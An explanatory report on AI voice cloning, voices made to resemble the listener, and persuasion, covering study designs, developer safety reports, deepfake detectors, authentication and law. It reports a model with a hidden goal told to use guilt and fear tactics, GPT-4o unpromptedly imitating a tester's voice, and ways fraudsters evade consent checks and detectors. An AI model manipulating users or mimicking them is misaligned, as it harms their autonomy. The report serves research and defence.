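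Akbulut and colleagues also told the model in one condition to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or fear. These tactics appeared in 30.3% of its replies about policy, compared with 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. But the model did not persuade significantly more people on policy. The same could be true of imitation, so a developer could measure how closely an assistant copies its users and still not know whether the copying influences them.

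All these conversations took place in writing, and the researchers did not vary whom the chatbot resembled. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) also concerns text. A chatbot can be very persuasive because it argues well, and such experiments can't show what a familiar voice would add.

### What developers have published

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), a safety report on the model then behind ChatGPT's voice mode, describes rare cases during testing in which the model, unprompted, spoke in a voice like the user's. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes an example in which the model shouts "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the tester's. This may have happened because GPT-4o generates speech by predicting what comes next in a conversation, and the user's voice is part of that conversation.

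OpenAI trained the model to use only preset voices made with actors. It also added a separate program that checks the voice as the model speaks and ends the conversation if the voice doesn't match. In the company's tests, this program caught every meaningful departure from the chosen voice, and its alarms were correct 96% of the time in English and 95% in other languages. They would probably be correct less often in everyday use, where real departures are rare and false alarms make up more of the total.

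*A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025), an outside evaluation, found that the model refused most tasks involving speakers' identities and avoided reproducing speech in other voices. *Moshi* (2024), a paper by the developers of another conversational voice model, likewise lists staying "consistent in its voice" as a safety result. These checks measure whether a model keeps to its own voice, but they can't measure how users would respond if it didn't.

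OpenAI tested whether GPT-4o's voice could change people's political preferences, using more than 3,800 participants in American states without a close Senate race. AI audio clips shifted opinions 78% as much as clips of a human speaker, and conversations with the AI shifted them 65% as much as conversations with a person. A week later, the AI's effects had almost disappeared (0.8% for conversations and −0.72% for clips).

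OpenAI rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as low for voice and medium for text. The two tests measured different outcomes and used different human comparisons, so the ratings don't show that GPT-4o was less persuasive when it spoke. OpenAI also doesn't report comparing a voice that resembled the listener's with one that didn't.

Reports on newer voice models contain less on the subject. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) covers the models that took over ChatGPT's voice conversations in July 2026 and can listen and speak at the same time. OpenAI tested them on real and synthetic voice requests and scored the safety of their responses in categories such as self-harm, illegal activity and emotional reliance. The scores are based on the content of a response, so the same words would presumably get the same score in any voice.

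OpenAI also had testers try to provoke impersonation, scams and manipulation. It says voice cloning and impersonation were "policy-compliant by default", but gives no figures, so readers can't tell how often testers tried or whether they looked for accidental imitation. The company assessed these models for three categories of severe risk, which don't include persuasion.

Two Google DeepMind reports have similar gaps. *Gemini 3.1 Flash Live* (2026) gives scores for reasoning about audio, following instructions and using software tools, but none for imitating the user. *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) warns that the translation system's voice can be inconsistent and may shift after a long pause. It doesn't report how often this happens or whether the voice ever shifts towards the user's. Both models build on Gemini 3 Pro, which Akbulut's team tested for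 manipulation, but neither report describes a similar test with speech.

A company that blocks imitation in its own assistant has less reason to study the effects. But OpenAI also sells developers the use of cloned voices if the speaker consents, and the effect on listeners matters a good deal for that product.

### The same clone for three listeners

A good experiment could start with pairs of people who know each other well, such as siblings or old friends. Everyone reads the same sentences aloud into the same kind of microphone, and the researchers clone all the voices with the same software. They then randomly assign each participant to read a message as text or to hear it in a clone of their own voice, their friend's or sibling's voice, or a stranger's voice. The stranger should match the participant in gender, approximate age and accent.

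Each clone appears in all three conditions. For example, a recording in Anna's cloned voice goes to Anna, her brother and someone who has never met her. The three groups then hear speech of the same quality on average, which matters because *Digital Lyrebirds* reports that people trusted clones more as the audio became clearer. Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan used a similar design to collect ratings from friends and strangers, and researchers could use it to study decisions too.

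| Comparison | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Stranger's clone and text | The effect of hearing a voice at all |
| Own clone and stranger's clone | The effect of resemblance to the listener |
| Friend's clone and stranger's clone | The effect of a familiar person's voice |

The wording has to be identical in every version, so the message can't name the speaker. People who hear the friend's voice can still tell who is supposedly speaking, but people who read the text can't. Adding a group that reads the message signed with the friend's name would help. If people trusted the signed text as much as the voice, the voice's advantage over the unsigned text would come from believing that the friend had sent the message.

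Researchers should vary disclosure independently of the voice. They would tell some participants nothing about the technology, others that the voice is synthetic, and others whose voice it copies. Schanke and colleagues never told the players in their trust game whose voice they were hearing.

Questions about whether the voice sounded real or familiar should come last. Asking them earlier would put participants on their guard.

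### Telling misplaced trust from trust in general

A voice that makes people more trusting may do them no harm. For example, someone who believes a correct warning about a gas leak because it comes in a friendly voice is better off. To test whether a voice misleads people, a study should use equal numbers of true and false messages on subjects that participants know little about.

Let T be the average rise in belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, after a true claim, and F the average rise after a false one. Then

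general trust = (T + F) / 2

discernment = T − F

Suppose a stranger's cloned voice raises belief in true claims by 8 points and in false ones by 4. General trust, the average of the two rises, is 6, and discernment, the true rise minus the false one, is 4. If a clone of the listener's own voice produces rises of 12 and 8, people believe both kinds of claim more, so general trust goes up to 10 but discernment is still 4. If the rises are 8 and 12 instead, general trust is again 10, but discernment falls to −4 because the voice raises belief in false claims more than in true ones. An experiment with only false claims would show greater gullibility in both cases and couldn't distinguish them. The same logic separates sensitivity from response bias in tests of detection.

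Participants could then bet part of a real bonus on whether each claim is true. The bet measures behaviour, the rating measures belief, and a separate question at the end can measure liking. Participants should be able to lose money by trusting the wrong message. In the game by Schanke and colleagues, the partner always rolled the die, so the results can't show whether a clone makes people trust a partner who is about to cheat them.

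### Greif's registered trust game

*Do You Trust Your Own Voice?* (Greif, 2024), a registered trial, has several of these features. The plan is to recruit 2,800 listeners online, with 400 in each of seven groups. One group gets no message, one reads a message, one hears it in a recording by the person who composed it, and four hear the same words in an artificial voice (a young woman, a middle-aged woman, a young man or a middle-aged man). The title seems to refer to the speakers, who later choose whether to send their own voice or an artificial one. Listeners never hear a copy of their own voice.

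Speaker and listener each start with 10 points. The listener sends the speaker any whole number of points from 0 to 10, the experimenter triples the amount, and the speaker decides what share to return. If the listener sends x points and the speaker returns a share r, then under the usual rules of such games

listener's points = 10 − x + 3rx

The listener therefore gains by sending points whenever r is more than a third. The registration gives the listener's payoff as 10 points plus whatever comes back. Taken literally, this would mean the listener loses nothing by sending points, but it is probably shorthand.

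The amount sent is a finer measure of trust than a choice between joining and staying out. Each listener decides twice, before and after the message, so Greif can compare the same person's two decisions. A coin toss determines which decision counts. Another group gets no message and waits ten seconds between the two decisions, which shows how much people change their minds without one. Some people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent, which would make the message look less effective than it is.

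The speakers are real people, and some will return more than others. The data could therefore show whether listeners send more to the speakers who return more, and whether an artificial voice makes listeners worse at this. Listeners decide how much to send before they judge whether the voice was real.

A researcher could test imitation by keeping these rules and replacing the four stock voices with clones of the listener, a friend and a matched stranger. Greif's results would mainly show whether artificial voices in general reduce trust in speakers. The trial was due to end in March 2025, but its registry entry, last updated in December 2024, lists no results or papers.

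### How many people it takes

Suppose that 75% of people comply with a request in a stranger's voice and 85% comply when the voice resembles their own. The number needed in each group to detect the difference is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two compliance rates. The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of finding a real one. The terms in square brackets add up to 0.1875 + 0.1275 = 0.315, and the squared difference is 0.01, so

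n = 7.85 × 0.315 / 0.01 ≈ 247

An experiment would need about 250 people per group. Smaller effects require many more, as the same formula shows.

| Compliance in the two groups | People needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 75% and 85% | about 250 |
| 79% and 86% | about 460 |
| 75% and 80% | about 1,090 |

The middle row shows the gap between the standard male voice and the clone in the conference version of Schanke and colleagues' trust game. Their study had about half as many people per voice as that row requires. Testing all three comparisons in the design above also makes a false positive more likely. With a standard correction, detecting even the ten-point difference requires about 330 people per group.

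Testing the effect of disclosure adds the most to the number of participants a study needs. To learn whether disclosure cancels a ten-point advantage from imitation, researchers have to compare the advantage with disclosure to the advantage without it, and both estimates are uncertain. They would need about 540 people in each of four groups, or about 2,080 in each if disclosure only halved the advantage.

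Greif calculated that 67 people per group would be enough for a medium-sized effect. The planned 400 could reveal one of about a fifth of a standard deviation, which is roughly the size of the clone's lead over the standard voice. But ten listeners get each message, and a charming or clumsy message will affect all ten. If m listeners share a message and a fraction ρ of the variation in decisions comes from the message itself, a group of n people is worth only

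effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten listeners per message and ρ = 0.05, 400 listeners provide about as much information as 276 independent ones. Using more speakers with fewer listeners each would reduce this loss but require more recording and cloning. Greif already planned to recruit 80 speakers to get 40 usable sets of artificial messages, because the software is unreliable.

### Repeated use, age and language

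An experiment can compare single messages cleanly, but people talk to voice assistants for months. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), a written conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. Between 36% and 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later, whereas the effects in OpenAI's voice test had almost disappeared within a week. The tests differed in too many ways to attribute the faster fading to the voice, but because effects can last for such different lengths of time, a study of imitation should contact its participants again.

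A study should also let participants learn from experience. For several weeks, they could use an assistant that has a voice like their own or a stranger's and sometimes gives wrong advice. If people use resemblance as a substitute for better information, as Hyun's results suggest, the similar voice's advantage should shrink as they learn how reliable the assistant is. It would be much more worrying if the advantage persisted even after they had seen the assistant give bad advice. Researchers would also have to count how many people drop out of each group, since those who find their own cloned voice creepy may stop using the assistant.

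A study needs enough older listeners to analyse them separately. Hearing loss could make them miss flaws in a clone or fail to notice whom it resembles. Clones can also be easier to understand than real speakers, so an older person might respond better to a clone only because it is clearer. A short hearing test and a few questions about the message would help separate comprehension from trust. Online recruitment probably won't reach many people in their eighties, and those it does reach may be unusually comfortable with technology.

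Results from English speakers may not apply elsewhere. Akbulut and colleagues found that results in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while Britain and the United States mostly did not differ significantly from each other. Cloning software may also work less well in some languages. OpenAI's testers heard GPT-4o speak other languages with a foreign accent, and a clone with the wrong accent may resemble neither the listener nor the friend. Before comparing countries, researchers should have native speakers rate the clones, because a voiceprint network trained mostly on English may score other languages differently.

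### How far researchers may deceive participants

An experiment on misplaced trust has to mislead some people, at least briefly. Akbulut and colleagues argue that researchers can't justify causing real harm, so their study used invented charities, investment funds and supplements, and participants lost little by making a bad choice. They stopped participants from leaving the browser window during the policy task, because a quick search would have revealed that the charities didn't exist. Afterwards, a video and a text explained the deception, and participants had to pass a quiz to show they had understood. An ethics committee at Google DeepMind, chaired by independent academics, supervised the work.

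OpenAI ran its study in states with safe Senate seats, presumably so that it couldn't affect an election. It also played participants recordings that argued for the opposite side, but only after they had completed the follow-up survey a week later. Anyone who skipped the survey may have missed the recordings, so it would be safer to send every participant a debriefing.

Greif's game needs less deception, because a real person is behind every message and decides how much to return. Experiments on imitation could copy this by having participants' friends write the messages. The clone would still misrepresent who is speaking, but researchers wouldn't have to invent a partner or a charity.

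The friend whose voice is cloned also has to agree to it, know what the clone will say and be able to have it deleted afterwards. The listener can't know all the details in advance without spoiling the test, but could agree to receive some misleading messages within the next month. This warning would make people more suspicious than usual, so the experiment would probably underestimate the effect. Researchers should explain the experiment carefully afterwards, because a participant who has just learned how well a clone can imitate their sister may start to doubt her real calls.

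Experiments would have to use small requests, such as a favour or a few dollars from a participant's bonus. An ethics committee could hardly approve a staged kidnapping, even if researchers explained it afterwards, because the fear would be real. Researchers can study mild time pressure and small losses, but would then have to extrapolate to a parent who thinks a child is in danger.

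## What reduces the risk

### Disclosure

Rules that require callers to disclose a synthetic voice protect people only from callers who obey them, such as banks, shops and political campaigns. A fraudster posing as someone's daughter won't disclose it. Experiments have produced conflicting results on how much disclosure changes what listeners do.

The largest effect of disclosure comes from the loan experiment in China. *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019) randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to sales calls from a chatbot or a human. According to New Neuromarketing, the callers offered to renew a loan on special terms for 24 hours, and the humans came from the best and worst fifths of the sales staff. When the chatbot didn't disclose that it was a chatbot, it sold as much as the best staff and about four times as much as the worst. Disclosing this at the start of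 the call cut its sales by 79.7%, to slightly below those of the worst staff (4 × 0.203 ≈ 0.8).

In the trust games by Schanke and colleagues, by contrast, disclosure had no detectable effect. One reason may be that borrowers want a caller who understands loans and their situation, and Luo and colleagues found that borrowers considered the disclosed chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic. A partner in the game only has to roll a die, so it needs neither knowledge nor empathy. Borrowers could also end the call early, and calls were much shorter after disclosure, whereas players heard a recorded message in a game they had already agreed to play. Many players had probably already recognized the rough voice as synthetic.

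Familiarity with AI may matter too, since disclosure did less damage among customers who had used it before. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a more recent experiment with 11,000 Chinese truck drivers, in which disclosure reduced responses by only about 11%. But a driver deciding whether to take a load may care less about empathy than a borrower does, so the smaller drop doesn't prove that people have got used to chatbots.

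The two field experiments show that disclosure can make people trust a machine less. Neither used a copy of the customer's voice, so they don't show that disclosure removes the advantage of a voice that resembles the listener's own. *Digital Lyrebirds* found no evidence that it does.

Companies can also offset the effects of disclosure. Xu and colleagues found that filler words and interjections made drivers more responsive and made up for some of the loss caused by disclosure. *When sales agents aren't human* (2025), a policy brief, recommends that companies disclose the bot before the conversation and give it humour, emojis and personalisation. Luo and colleagues found that disclosing later also reduced the damage, but by then the chatbot may have done most of its persuading. A useful rule would therefore need to specify when a company must disclose.

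A disclosure rule would have to specify what companies must disclose. In his Jotwell review, Zamir doubts that disclosure duties work in general, and he sees too little reason to ban companies from imitating customers' voices. But he argues that customers have a right to know about the imitation, even if knowing doesn't change their behaviour. Such a rule might work mainly by deterring companies from imitating customers, since few would want to begin a sales call by saying that they had modelled the voice on the customer's.

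### Controls on cloning services

Companies that sell voice cloning can ask for proof that the speaker agrees. OpenAI requires a recording of the speaker's consent, and Saygili and colleagues make the speaker read a random sentence live. Either check should stop someone who has only a clip from social media. A fraudster can get around these checks by running an open-source program, or perhaps by using a clone made elsewhere to read the consent statement. Consent checks make fraud less convenient, but how much fraud they prevent depends on how many fraudsters turn to these workarounds.

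Consent requirements offer less protection against a company that imitates its own customers. A customer might technically consent by accepting long terms of service that mention "voice features". Limiting which voices an assistant can produce is more effective. For example, OpenAI restricts GPT-4o to preset voices, which keeps it from drifting into the user's voice. But OpenAI imposed that limit on itself, and a company that wants to imitate its customers has no reason to do the same.

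Providers can also add a watermark, a faint signal that people can't hear but software can find. A watermark doesn't become less useful as clones improve, unlike a detector that looks for flaws in synthetic speech. But it identifies only speech from providers that use one, so its absence doesn't show that a voice is real. Phone networks and meeting software could also remove the watermark, because they discard sound that listeners don't need. Finding a watermark shows that the speech is synthetic, but it doesn't show that the call is fraudulent.

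### Detectors on clean recordings

The best automatic detectors make almost no mistakes on clean recordings. Podonos, a company that evaluates voice technology, tests detectors on 4,524 short English clips, half real, and keeps the answers secret. Selvarajan, Verma and Singh (2026) report in *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* that 13 of 28 detectors scored above 95% in October 2026, up from two of eight in May. Two detectors from their own company, Neural Defend, shared first place with three mistakes each. Nine of the 11 detectors that anyone can download scored between 48% and 63%, when guessing would give 50%.

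The leading scores may somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. Most vendors run their own detectors, submit the answers and see the score before deciding whether to publish it. The real clips also come from three well-known public collections, so a detector might do well partly by recognising those collections.

A single accuracy figure also doesn't show which mistakes a detector makes. Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* reports that Hive's detector missed 30.5% of the fakes and flagged 2.4% of real speech as fake, while Reality Defender's missed 3.6% of the fakes and flagged 53.7% of real speech. A bank that used Reality Defender's detector at that setting would treat more than half of its genuine callers as impostors.

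Detectors also have trouble with unfamiliar speech systems. The detector that Müller and Choong used was right 94.5% of the time overall, but it caught only 83.7% of fakes from systems that work like language models. Singh, Nair and colleagues (2026) found in *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* that a detector could work well on one type of speech generator and fail on another. They work for a company that sells a detector, and they report that this detector did well on all three generators they tested.

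Training detectors on more varied data can narrow the gap. In *A Data-Centric Approach to Generalizable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2025), this raised the detection rate for speech from one commercial service, MiniMax, from 76.5% to 91.9%. But developers have to keep adding speech from new systems to the training data, and a fraudster can choose a system that they haven't added yet.

### Detectors on calls

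Researchers often report a detector's equal error rate, which is the percentage of fakes it misses when its threshold is set so that it wrongly flags the same percentage of real clips. A lower rate is better, and 50% is no better than guessing.

Xue, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *RTCFake*, sent real and synthetic speech through Zoom, WeChat and five other services. A detector trained on the original recordings had an equal error rate of 5.4% on similar recordings and 13.8% on the transmitted ones, with a range of 6.8% to 20.4% across services. These services compress speech and suppress noise, which can erase the small traces that detectors rely on. When the team trained the detector on pairs of original and transmitted recordings to teach it to use features that survive transmission, its equal error rate on transmitted speech fell to 6.8%.

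Simpler detectors may lose more accuracy. *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?* (Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz, 2026) found that the equal error rate of a detector based on 36 measurements of the sound rose from 9.5% to 23.5% when the compression didn't match its training data.

Results for phone audio vary. *AUDDT* (Zhu, Guimarães and colleagues, 2025) tested a widely used detector on 31 collections of audio. The detector stayed above 90% accuracy on simulated telephone speech but fell to near chance on speech collected outside the laboratory. It also labelled 82% of real recordings as fake after noise-removal software had cleaned them. This suggests it may be unreliable on video calls, where such software is common.

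The most realistic test comes from Microsoft. In *On Deepfake Voice Detection* (Delgado, Ramondetti and colleagues, 2025), 80 people acted out honest and fraudulent calls to a bank's call centre, using ten speech generators and at least 16 types of phone. The researchers set the detector to flag 1% of genuine speech. It caught 88.2% of the fakes that callers fed directly into the phone and 76.3% of those they played through a loudspeaker.

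The kind of training data mattered more than the size of the detector. A model about one-ninetieth the size, trained partly on speech sent through real phone calls, caught 89.4% of the fakes that were fed in directly, though it did worse on those played through a loudspeaker.

These detectors would still raise many false alarms. Suppose again that one call in 100 uses a clone. Out of 10,000 calls, the Microsoft detector would catch 76 to 88 of the 100 fakes and flag 99 genuine calls, so a little under half its alarms would be correct. That is much better than the 2% calculated earlier for human listeners. But if only one call in 1,000 is fake, about 7% of the alarms would be correct. A bank could reasonably respond to an alarm with an extra identity check, but it shouldn't just hang up.

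Even a perfect detector of synthetic speech would flag a cancer patient who speaks through a clone of their own voice, and it would miss a fraudster who doesn't use a synthetic voice. It would also do little about a company's assistant that is made to resemble the customer, since the customer may already know that the assistant is synthetic.

### Voices as passwords

Some banks have let customers identify themselves by voiceprint, but good clones undermine this method. On one voiceprint network, clones made by ZONOS3-Mini scored closer to the original clip than the speakers' own second recordings did. A bank that used this network with a threshold low enough to recognise customers from one day to the next would also let in many clones.

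Asking the caller to repeat a random sentence stops a fraudster who has only a recording, but not one who can type the sentence into cloning software that responds in a fraction of a second.

A bank can add a detector, but fraudsters may use speech generators it has never encountered. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested detection on eight recent systems that were absent from the training data, and performance collapsed. Fraudsters can also call more than once. If the detector misses a share m of fakes and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts gets past it is

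1 − (1 − m)^k

The Microsoft detector missed 23.7% of loudspeaker fakes. If attempts were independent, a fraudster who tried three times would have about a 56% chance (1 − 0.763³) of getting at least one fake past it. The true figure might be lower because repeated attempts with the same clone aren't really independent, but a fraudster could make a new clone for each call.

In 2024, OpenAI recommended that institutions phase out voice authentication for bank accounts. Confirming a login in the bank's app has its own weaknesses, but better voice cloning doesn't make it less secure.

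### Checks that don't depend on the voice

The simplest defence against a call that imitates a relative or manager is to hang up and call the real person on a number the recipient already has. A fraudster can make a call appear to come from a relative's phone, but calling that relative's number normally reaches the relative. Calling back also means the recipient doesn't have to judge whether the voice is real.

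Xavier recommends the same principle for organisations. Employees should confirm any sensitive request through a separate channel, such as a call to a number already on file. They could also ask the requester to approve a phone notification or quote a one-time code. He argues that an attacker would then have to take over both channels at once. This is plausible, but he doesn't test it.

Calling back can fail when the relative doesn't answer. If a daughter is in class with her phone off, the unanswered call may seem to a frightened parent to confirm the kidnapping. It would help to have the numbers of her friends, school or workplace, and to have someone else make the calls while the parent stays on the line.

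Participants in *You Creep! It Really Worked!* also suggested agreeing on a code word in advance. This works even if nobody can reach the relative, but a panicking parent may forget to ask for the word, and a child in real trouble may forget it. Agreeing on the word in person is safer, because a fraudster who has the family's messages could find it there.

For company payments, a second approver helps only if that person checks independently. If a fake request has a 30% chance of fooling each of two employees and they check separately, the chance that it fools both is 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second employee approves because the first one did, or because both joined the same fake video call, the chance could stay close to 30%. In the Hong Kong fraud, adding more people to the meeting would not have been an independent check.

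None of these habits protects customers from a company that imitates them. A customer who calls back will reach the real company and may hear the same voice, made to resemble their own.

### Training and warnings

Practice makes people only slightly better at detecting fakes, and some comply despite their doubts, so training may help more if it teaches people to stop and check.

Some newer training lets people practice dealing with scams instead of just reading about them. *ImmuniFraug* (2026) describes a program in which students talk to simulated scammers. One poses as someone they know, such as a tutor, in a voice that imitates the real person or sounds familiar. *ShieldUp!* (2025) describes a game based on inoculation theory, the idea that exposure to a weak form of manipulation helps people resist it later. The paper argues that teaching people a fixed list of warning signs may leave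 them unprepared for new scams. That seems right for voice cloning, where a list that includes robotic speech as a warning sign would already be out of date.

A warning during the call could help people who have forgotten their training. The system in *SCRIPTMIND* (2026) uses a language model to recognise the typical stages of a phone scam from what the caller says, so it could work equally well whether the voice is cloned, generic synthetic or human. *SCRIPTMIND* tested the warnings by showing participants a simulated call from someone posing as a prosecutor and asking whether they believed each statement was part of a scam. Some participants received warnings, and a control group didn't.

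This measures belief more directly than most studies of voice imitation. But participants had already been warned, by reading that the call might be a scam, and they were watching a video rather than protecting their own money. A more useful test would stage a harmless call weeks after the training and count how many people called back. It should also include genuine requests, to check whether the training makes people ignore relatives who really need help.

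### What the law covers

In February 2024, the FCC, the American communications regulator, unanimously ruled that AI-generated voices count as "artificial" under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts automated calls. The ruling specifically mentions voice cloning, according to Mintz's *Telephone and Texting Compliance News* (2024). JD Supra's *FCC Rules AI-Generated Voices Fall Under TCPA Restrictions* explains that callers using these voices need prior consent, except in an emergency or when an exemption applies. They must also identify who is responsible for the call and offer a way to opt out of sales calls.

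Shortly before the ruling, thousands of voters in New Hampshire received a call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting in the primary. The FCC later proposed a $6 million fine for the political consultant responsible. The law lets the authorities punish such calls when they can identify the caller, which is much harder with an anonymous fraudster.

In autumn 2026, the FCC considered loosening the rules for political calls. Swenson (2026) reports in *FCC considers allowing more political robocalls before midterms* that the Club for Growth, a conservative group, asked for a waiver to let political organisations call mobile phones with artificial voices without consent. The group said the waiver would help these organisations reach more voters, including in other languages. In *Stop Efforts to Greenlight AI Robocalls Ahead of the Midterms*, written for the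 National Consumer Law Center, Rouzer (2026) warned that the waiver could spread clones of recognisable voices. Some laws against deceiving or intimidating voters would still have applied under the waiver.

Other laws cover impersonation or the right to one's own voice. The table summarises how they might apply to the two main kinds of imitation. The last column is an interpretation, not settled law.

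| Rule | What it mainly does | Clone of another person | Imitation of the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCC ruling, 2024 | Requires consent for calls with AI voices | Covered, even if the clone is accurate | Allowed if the user agreed to automated calls |
| FTC impersonation rule, 2024 | Bans posing as a business or government agency | Covers a fake official, but not a fake daughter | Not covered |
| Tennessee's ELVIS Act, 2024 | Protects people's voices from unauthorised use | Covered | Probably not, if only the user hears it |
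| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Requires disclosure of AI systems and deepfakes | Covered | The company must disclose the AI, but perhaps not the imitation |

Faking a kidnapping over the phone is already a crime in the United States, whatever voice the caller uses. Laws about voices matter more when someone uses a clone without committing fraud. Tennessee already has such a law, and the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill that senators reintroduced in 2025, would let people across the country control realistic digital copies of their voice and likeness.

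The EU's AI Act has the broadest disclosure duties. Under Article 50, people must be told when they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious. Providers must mark synthetic audio so that software can recognise it, and those who use deepfakes must disclose that the content is artificial. As adopted in 2024, the Act set these duties to start on 2 August 2026.

It is doubtful whether a self-similar assistant counts as a deepfake under the Act. The definition requires the audio to resemble an existing person and falsely appear authentic. A clone of the user's voice meets the first condition but may not meet the second, because users know that they aren't the ones speaking. A voice that is only somewhat similar to theirs may not meet either. The Act covers imitation of writing style even less, because its duty to label AI-generated text mainly applies to text published to inform the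 public. A chatbot could imitate the style of its user's emails in a private conversation and comply by making clear that it is a chatbot.

The Act also bans certain manipulative techniques, including ones that people don't consciously notice. A self-similar voice could be such a technique, but the ban applies only if the voice seriously distorts people's decisions and is likely to cause significant harm. A company that uses a self-similar voice to sell slightly more insurance would probably not violate the ban.

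Privacy law may offer more protection, because a company needs a sample of a customer's voice to imitate it. Illinois, for example, requires private companies to get written consent before they collect a voiceprint. Such a law could stop a call centre from secretly computing a voiceprint during a conversation, but it wouldn't prevent the centre from guessing the customer's gender, age and accent and choosing a generic synthetic voice to match.
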